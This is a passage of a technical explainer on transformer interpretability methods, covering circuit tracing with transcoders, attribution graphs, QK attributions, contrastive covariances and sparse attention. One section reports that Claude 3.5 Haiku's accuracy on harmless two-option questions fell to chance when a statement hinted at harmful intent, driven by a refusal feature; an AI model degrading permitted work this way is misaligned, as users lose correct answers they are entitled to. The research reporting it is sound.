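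Entropy can help detect hallucinations even when the decoded distribution is not meaningful, because it only has to differ between correct and hallucinated answers, whatever the reason. The second of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, where the logit lens is least trustworthy, was the best single layer for detecting hallucinations on HaluEval from residual stream entropy, with an AUC of 0.70.

The entropy of an attention output also does not measure how much attention changed the prediction. Yang and colleagues caution that it describes an isolated contribution, not a prediction of the next token. They also normalise each output before decoding it, which removes its length. A tiny output and a huge one that point in the same direction therefore have the same entropy, although only the huge one could move the residual stream far.

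Measuring the residual stream's entropy between the attention heads and the MLP would come closer to locating a change, because the difference before and after each component would show its effect on the entropy. Yang and colleagues tried this intermediate entropy as an alternative input to their hallucination detector. Adding it to the residual stream entropy raised the average AUC only from 0.817 to 0.827, while TriLens reached 0.869 in the same runs.

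In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed either the attention updates or the MLP updates of a trained GPT-style model from a chosen layer onwards, then measured the entropy of the final prediction. The entropy varied strongly with the starting layer when they suppressed the MLP updates, but stayed fairly stable when they suppressed the attention updates. The MLPs therefore seem to have had more influence on how far the prediction narrowed, at least in this model. However, suppressing a whole type of component cannot identify which head or input token was responsible.

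## Circuit tracing: a graph of features with attention held fixed

Circuit tracing tries to identify the steps in the network that narrow a prediction, and the connections between them. An entropy profile shows only when the narrowing happens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the method, using a small 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, the researchers draw a graph that runs from the input tokens through intermediate steps to the output logits, then test parts of it by intervening on the model. This makes the method mechanistic, but like ALTI-Logit, it treats the prompt's attention weights as constants.

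### Features and transcoders

The intermediate steps in the graph are features. A feature is a direction in activation space, found by a separately trained network, that ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or basketball. The graph uses features instead of neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept across many neurons.

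The separate network is a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits in GPT-2 Small. The better-known sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself, so it can show what the vector contains but not what the next MLP does with it. A transcoder stands in for the MLP's computation, so a feature can be followed through that step.

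Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With xₗ for the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations aₗ and the estimated MLP output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

The encoder matrix Eₗ determines what the features respond to, and the decoder matrices D determine what they write. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the gap between ŷₗ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

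Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs simpler. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders, one per layer, represent this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1.

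### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model, but its errors accumulate across layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, as ALTI-Logit does. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.

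The local replacement model has exactly the same output logits as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the computation correctly.

The benefit of freezing is that everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is now linear. The direct effect of a source feature s on a later target feature t, which is the weight of the edge between them, is

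A(s→t) = aₛ Σₗ eₜ · Pₗ dₗ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₗ is the vector it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the encoder vector with which the target reads the residual stream. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's. Pₗ adds up all routes from the source's position to the target's. A route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through a head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by W_OV. No route goes through another MLP, because the transcoder's other features account for those effects separately.

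In "Anna thanked her", suppose again that a gratitude feature at "thanked" has an activation of 3. The head at "her" gives "thanked" an attention weight of 0.24. The head's OV circuit transforms the feature's vector, and the dot product of the result with the encoder vector of a "ways of thanking" feature is 2. If this is the only route between the two features, the edge connecting them is 3 × 0.24 × 2 = 1.44. Edges of 0.50 from the embedding of "her" and −0.30 from an error term would bring the target feature's total input to 1.64. If this total exceeds the feature's threshold, it is also the feature's activation.

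An edge to an output logit works the same way, with the token's unembedding weights in place of the encoder vector. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) first subtract the average unembedding vector, since only differences between output logits matter. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. With a limit of 7,500 features per graph, their computation took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

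### Pruning the graph

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of node: input embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove those with little influence on the output. They drop the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to one. If A is now the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

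B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output logit receives 6 from one feature, −2 from a second and 2 from an error node. The shares are calculated from absolute values, so they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second feature counts as positive influence even though it lowers the logit. If half of the first feature's input comes from the input tokens and half from another error node, the tokens' influence through that feature is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the second feature gets all its input from the tokens, that adds 0.2, for a total of 0.5.

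By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Researchers still have to interpret the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

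### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to construct the acronym.

In the graph, three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Ameisen and colleagues group three features that respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because they matter here only for the word's initial D. This group has positive edges to features at the last position that promote tokens beginning with D. The heads' OV circuits carry the information to the last position, where MLPs amplify it. "Analytics" similarly activates features for an A in second place. These feed into features for "DA" and then for "DAG", which raise the output logit of "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that has already begun with N.

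To test these paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activations and measured the effect on the other groups and the output. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and the "DA" features weakened when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed. But reversing the single feature for an A in second place had only a minor effect on the output, and they had to set it to −5 times its normal value to see a clear effect.

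### How closely does the graph match the model?

Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement model chose the same top token as the 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the features alone often failed to reproduce the model's answer.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. In the pruning example it would be 0.5. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors. The two completeness scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

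Newer transcoders have not removed the problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, because middle layers are harder to reconstruct. Over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base, this gave an average replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.589 for a JumpReLU transcoder. About 38% of the influence on the output therefore still came from uninterpretable error nodes. Errors can also cluster where they most hinder the analysis. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused.

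Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The two agreed moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but part of this agreement comes from the design of the test. Because they also held attention weights fixed during the interventions, suppressing feature A is almost bound to change feature B as predicted if the graph has a direct edge from A to B. A more informative test is whether the change carries on from B to C and then to the output.

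One such test uses the addition prompt "36+59=". In Haiku's graph for this prompt, one pathway works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and changed the answer from 95 to 98, while the features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact. The graph had predicted this separation, but not which wrong digit would appear.

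The local replacement model matches the original model less closely as the effects of a change pass through more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4 at that layer and grew over the following layers. They also usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. The case studies are therefore good evidence for the broad pathways they describe, but poor evidence that the edge weights are accurate.

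Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun, and the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model contained "accountant" features that led to "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely where the models had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong, while multiplying random features as a control did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was the more common "a".

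A transcoder can also get the right outputs by a different method from the model's, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a lack of mechanistic faithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a small model that computes a logical formula by a known series of steps. The transcoder can rewrite the series as a sum of single steps that match the model's behaviour but hide its intermediate steps. Training encourages such shortcuts because, once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers as well adds little to the training loss. The simplification in the Copenhagen example has the same drawback, since the cross-layer graph left out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, which the per-layer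 graph showed.

The choice of features can also hide an algorithm. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and do not recover the helix. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

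### Features instead of tokens

ALTI-Logit and circuit tracing both start from an output logit and work backwards through frozen attention, but they produce different kinds of explanation.

| | ALTI-Logit | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Constant | Constant |
| Unit of explanation | Input tokens | Features, traced back to input tokens |
| MLPs | Terms with no credit to any token | Transcoder features and error terms |
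| Route back to the input | Estimated mixing shares | Linear paths, exact in the local replacement model |
| Extra training | None | A transcoder for each model |
| Interventions on internals in the original paper | No | Yes |

The prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows how attribution to tokens differs from attribution to features. A token attribution could divide the credit for "Austin" among "capital", "state", "Dallas" and the other words, but it could not include "Texas", which is not in the prompt. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found Texas features in the graph for Gemma 2 2B, between the features for the prompt's words and the answer.

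They then tested whether the model used those features. Using a slightly reworded prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and added California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, at ten times their usual strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer, at 0.30. Because these changes were far outside the features' normal range, they are stronger evidence that the features can control the answer than of how much the features contributed to it originally.

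ALTI-Logit is harder to test in this way because a token's share of a vector doesn't correspond to any single thing in the network that researchers could change. They can delete the token, but this changes every later computation that used it, including the attention weights. By contrast, they can suppress a feature at one position and over a chosen range of layers.

ALTI-Logit takes much less compute to apply to a new model than circuit tracing, which needs a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. Researchers can skip this step if someone has already trained a transcoder for their model. Hanna and colleagues' open-source library, circuit-tracer, includes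 pre-trained transcoders for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, along with code for building graphs, pruning them and intervening on features. It can also explain the difference between two output logits, as ALTI-Logit does for "has" and "have". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets people use the library on some models without writing code.

### What frozen attention leaves out

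In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly because it affected where the heads attended. If so, the graph would miss its contribution. The edges run through the OV circuits, which determine what moves between positions given the attention weights, but leave out the QK circuits, which determine the weights themselves.

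In the acronym example, the graph still covers most of the interesting steps, but on other prompts the main thing to explain is why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and a direct path from the letter itself. That explains how the letter reached the output, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

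Further investigation revealed three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer. They plausibly draw a head's attention to the correct option, and the head then copies that option's letter. Ameisen and colleagues state that much of this is conjecture. They found many prompts where the missing QK circuits made their graphs "essentially useless", including simple ones where the model repeats a name from earlier in the text.

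Interventions that hold attention fixed cannot expose the gap. In the "Anna thanked her" example, blocking attention to "Anna" raised the head's total for "warmly", although Anna's own contribution was positive. Suppose a feature at "Anna" attracts the head's attention and adds a little to "warmly". A graph would give the feature a positive edge, and an intervention with frozen attention would confirm it. In the real model, where attention can change, suppressing the feature could make "warmly" more likely.

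An edge also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because it adds up every route. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) divides edges in GPT-2 graphs among the heads that contribute to them. In one example, more than 40 heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution. After further training that made attention sparse, five heads were enough in a comparable case. One head's attention weights in the ordinary model would therefore show only a small part of that connection.

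ALTI-Logit has the same limitation. It would credit the letter "B", or whichever tokens had contributed to the vectors the heads copied, without showing why the heads attended to that option. AttnLRP does credit the queries and keys, but it only produces scores for input tokens and does not identify the features that matched. Extending the graph to attention means adding that match to it. Neuronpedia already offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, in which replacement attention units from the OpenMOSS project appear as nodes alongside the transcoder features.

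## QK attributions: explaining why a head attends where it does

Circuit tracing can show that heads carried information from one position to another, but not why they attended where they did. The explanation has to start from the attention logit, the score a head gives a position before its softmax. (In this section, "logit" means an attention logit unless the text says "output logit".) In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) divided this score among pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. They call the result a QK attribution. They also measured how much each head contributes to an edge in an attribution graph, to find which heads needed explaining.

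### Splitting a logit into feature pairs

An attention logit is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the residual stream vector at each of the two positions as long as the other vector stays fixed. Let x be the vector at the attending position and y the vector at the position it attends to. If W_QK includes the division by √dₖ, the logit is

z = xᵀ W_QK y

A sparse autoencoder can describe each vector as a sum of features:

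x = Σₘ aₘ fₘ + b + e

y = Σₙ cₙ fₙ + b + r

Each f is a feature's direction, and a and c are the activations at the two positions. The vector b is the autoencoder's constant bias, while e and r are errors, the parts of x and y that it fails to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives

z = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ cₙ fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ

 + Σₘ aₘ fₘᵀ W_QK (b + r) + Σₙ cₙ (b + e)ᵀ W_QK fₙ

 + (b + e)ᵀ W_QK (b + r)

The first line has one term for every pair of active features. The second pairs features with biases and errors, and the third contains only biases and errors. The terms add up exactly to the logit, but as in circuit tracing, the error terms guarantee this even when the features are poor.

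In "Anna thanked her", the head at "her" gave "Anna" a logit of 2. Suppose two features are active at each position. The table multiplies their activations (in brackets) by how strongly they interact through W_QK.

| Feature at "her" | "Female name" at "Anna" (3) | "First word" at "Anna" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Female pronoun" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Object of a verb" (1) | 1 × 3 × −0.3 = −0.9 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

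The four terms sum to 1.8, and the bias and error terms supply the other 0.2. In this example, the head attends to "Anna" mainly because a female pronoun matches a female name, while the −0.9 term lowers the score. Neither effect is visible in the attention weight of 0.67. The negative term makes sense because an object pronoun rarely refers to the subject of its own verb (Anna would have thanked "herself").

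A real list is much longer. With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and interpret the largest. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had tried to shorten the list by training query and key features that could each interact with only one partner. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to reproduce the model's attention weights accurately with a reasonably small number of active features.

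### Which heads carry an edge?

An edge in an ordinary attribution graph sums the contributions of every route between two features, and a route can pass through several heads in sequence. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route has 13 options at each layer, since it can also stay in the residual stream. Five layers therefore allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, before counting the positions they might pass through.

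Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by reading features from the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in sequence. The contribution of head h to an edge, called its head loading, is

Lₕ = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Wʰ_OV vₛ) Aʰ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, and Aʰ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.3 and an OV match of 1 has a loading of 3 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.8. A second head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV match of 0.1 has a loading of 3 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The first head accounts for most of the edge, although its attention weight is only a third as large.

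They also tried adding features for the output of each attention layer and, separately, replacing the attention layers with trained substitutes. Both approaches accumulated more reconstruction error, so error nodes dominated the graphs. But reading the residual stream leaves no transcoders to stand in for the MLPs, so the part of an edge that passes through an MLP is no longer linear and may describe only what happens on one particular prompt.

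### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. The original attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name.

The QK attributions suggest two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt", mostly because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". These heads carry the title forward, so the position of "Sally" now contains the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

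To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their keys. The heads' OV circuits still received the original vector and could have copied "Sally", yet Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the match itself matters.

They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it. A head can therefore have a large loading without being necessary for the answer.

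In the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue", one logit can combine separate matches. At the second "Mary", one feature matches the token after "Mary", while another matches the name of an aunt or uncle. Both match features at "Sue", but the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are small. The heads also generally tend to attend to names, which appears as a term between the query's bias and name features. None of these terms explains how the model would choose between two aunts mentioned at different points, and Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

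### Choosing an answer

For the question about the end of the Second World War, the QK attributions support Ameisen and colleagues' conjecture that features marking the correct option attract a head's attention. Key-side "correct answer" features raise the attention logit when paired with query-side features that represent the need to answer a multiple-choice question. They also interact positively with the query's bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside such questions.

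Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and, in some trials, adding them to option A or C. They report that this validated the mechanism. They could not find out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the same kind of head on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly until the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user intended harm. Its accuracy then fell to 48.1%, about chance. Yet in 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model apparently still distinguished the two.

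The QK attributions pointed to a negative interaction in which a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side lowered the logits of positions with "harm detection" features. The positive match with "correct answer" was still there, but the negative interaction often outweighed it, so the heads attended to the wrong option. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the suppression was limited to the queries of some middle-layer heads.

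The key side was harder to control. Suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over more features and layers than its tendency to refuse. They also could not explain the interactions they found between the refusal feature and the error terms.

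### Bananas, yellow and red

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question. The features at "banana" that fed into the answer were fairly similar in both cases, but different heads carried them.

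One group, called concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and the other, called discordance heads, does so when they conflict. The combination of "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention logits of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the opposite. The OV circuits then turn information about the banana into features for a plausible property, which lead to "Yes", or for a discordant statement, which lead to "No". A heat map could show that a head attended from "red" to "banana", but not that it did so because the two conflict.

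In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer, but turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No". Perhaps several heads check different aspects of a statement, so one conflict is enough to reject it.

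The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". When the model reads "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five matches the 5 in the concordance heads and the 6 in the discordance heads. This suggests that the model can check one property of a sum without calculating the answer. However, the evidence for arithmetic comes from attention weights and QK attributions, without the interventions that support the banana example.

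### The same heads on other text

A head's role on one prompt may be a small part of what it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for studying heads across a wide range of text. When they used it on the head that selects answers, none of the examples that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. In a sentiment classification prompt and in a dialogue, the head also seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Their best guess is that these are all one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced and cannot describe it precisely enough to test.

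QK attributions can also suggest an incorrect rule. The model splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776" for 1776, and one early head attends from the second token to the first. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the specific three digits that follow, which suggests a rule that would apply to all thousand years. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

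In other cases, the attributions explain attention that looks random. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature with a "Zambian" feature at "a". An earlier head had copied the "Zambian" feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits a wider pattern in which the head attends to places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city.

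### From the logit to the attention weight

QK attribution explains a logit, but the attention weight also depends on the logits of all the other positions. In "Anna thanked her", raising the logit of "thanked" from 1 to 2 would cut the weight on "Anna" from 0.67 to 0.47 without changing any term in Anna's own logit. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Luger and colleagues still studied one pair of positions at a time. They note that they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", because a head could implement it by giving A a higher logit than B.

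*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ACC++, a method that explains the attention weight itself. ACC++ first splits W_QK into pairs of directions, each with one direction for queries and one for keys. A candidate "signal" is what one earlier component, such as a head or MLP, writes along one of these directions. ACC++ estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight. It then removes signals one at a time, starting with the most influential, and recalculates the softmax over all positions until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation, and repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote them produces a circuit.

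ACC++ needs far fewer connections than an earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation to attention and identified components and directions separately. On the indirect object task that Ferrando and colleagues also used, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 connections to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and Franco and colleagues tested whether the description fitted the text that activated the signal better than it fitted random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

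They also found that the same heads can attend for different reasons. Across prompts in four languages, the model reused many components but often sent them signals specific to one language. In GPT-2, the signals used to identify the recipient depended strongly on the order of the names.

Positional information causes another difficulty. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. If R is the rotation for the distance between two tokens, the logit becomes

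z = xᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K y / √dₖ

The head therefore has no single W_QK, and part of the logit comes from positional information that the residual stream does not contain. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotary encoding, though they expect the basic idea to extend to all the common designs. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, they can move the rotations and any bias terms into the token vectors. Each head then has one matrix, which they can analyse in the same way at every distance.

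### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split logits without training an autoencoder. A researcher instead chooses a property in advance and collects query-key pairs that match on it and pairs that do not. The method averages the products of query and key entries in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

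ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference ΔC contains only the interactions that depend on the property. Factoring ΔC gives the directions that represent the property in queries and in keys. The property's rank is the number of directions needed to capture 99% of ΔC's squared size.

Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that retrieve information from a list. Given "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z", a model could find the jam by its place in the list or by its identity. In Llama, place usually had rank 2 or 3, while identity had rank 9 or 10. Other heads pick out items of a requested category, and in these heads each category, such as fruits or animals, had rank 1.

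To check these directions, they swapped the corresponding parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either place or identity moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions of the same rank had a negligible effect. For categories, the swap did not move all the attention, so those heads must also use something else.

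The same directions divide each logit into three parts:

z = z_place + z_identity + z_rest

The first two come from projecting the query onto the place and identity directions, and z_rest is what they leave unexplained. In Lee and colleagues' example, identity seems to matter more than place, perhaps because it has more directions. Place also adds to the logit of one incorrect box, and identity adds to that of another. The attention weights alone might not reveal these mistakes. If the two sets of directions overlap, the set that comes first gets credit for the overlap, so the split depends on the order. A large remainder is not always a serious gap, because adding the same amount to every position's logit does not change the attention weights.

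The main limitation is that researchers must know what to look for. In small heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct ranks when the head had enough dimensions to represent both properties separately. Heads with too few dimensions compressed the properties into overlapping directions, which made the recovered ranks unreliable.

### Simplifying attention itself

Another approach is to make the attention itself easier to explain, as the OpenMOSS replacement units do. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, graphs that use these units list the pairs of query and key features behind each unit's attention. But Luger and colleagues point out that the units learn new QK circuits, so an explanation of why a unit attends somewhere may not apply to the original heads.

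In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (previously titled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*), Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) change the model instead. They add a gate to every connection between two positions in a head. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original value. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 0.44% remained active, and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

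The attribution graphs for GPT-2 became much easier to explain, as the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than the original to account for 90% of an edge. Calculating these contributions took several minutes per graph instead of several hours, because closed connections contribute nothing.

The earlier comparison of more than 40 heads with five used the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, the five heads attend directly from the last position to "large". Their keys respond to features for both "opposite" and "large", and their queries respond mainly to features for bracketed tokens. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found when Haiku completed a similar prompt in French. In Haiku, however, the "opposite" features mainly affected the queries, and suppressing them made the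 model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large". The two models may therefore use the same information in different places, the sparse model in its keys and Haiku in its queries.

An explanation of the sparse model also may not explain the original. When Draye and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by their importance on two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the top heads were the same before and after the training. For individual connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They expected such differences because the training is meant to reorganise the computation, but anyone who wants to know why the original GPT-2 attended to a word still has to test the explanation on the original model.

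## Why theory uses attention logits and observation uses attention weights

QK attributions split an attention logit into terms, but researchers describing what a head does on real text nearly always report attention weights. (In this section, "logit" alone again means an attention logit.) There are good reasons for both practices.

A logit is the dot product of one query and one key. Because it is linear in each of them, theorists can split either vector into parts and add up the results, as the expansion into feature pairs does. A change at a third position doesn't affect the logit. Logits are also easy to bound, since they can't exceed the length of the query times the length of the key. A weight has none of these properties, because it depends on every position the head can attend to.

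Observers use attention weights because they want to know how much a head takes from each position, and the weight sets this by multiplying that position's value vector. A logit of 2 could correspond to almost any weight, depending on the other logits. Weights are also nonnegative and sum to one for each query, so averaging them over many heads still gives a share of attention, whereas averaging raw logits does not. For example, *FocuSFT* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning models on long texts, reports that the queries in a model's response gave 13.5% of their attention to the content of the context under standard training and 41.4% under the new method, averaged over 28 layers.

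### What survives the softmax

For one query, the weight on position j is

Aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If we add a constant c to all the query's logits, every exponential grows by the factor exp(c), which cancels. This property is called shift invariance. Dividing one weight by another also cancels the denominator:

Aᵢ / Aⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

Taking the logarithm of a weight shows how much of the logit we can get back:

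ln Aⱼ = zⱼ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The last term is the same for every position. In "Anna thanked her", where the logits were 2, 1 and 0, the logarithms of the weights are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps of one are intact, and only the starting point is missing. The softmax therefore removes a single number per query, and that number has no effect on the head's output. (On a computer, a weight that rounds to zero loses its logit altogether.)

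The scale does change. Weights of 0.001 and 0.00001 look the same on a heat map, although their logits differ by 4.6. At the top of the range, the same difference could separate a position that gets nearly all the attention from one that gets about 1%.

### Competition between positions

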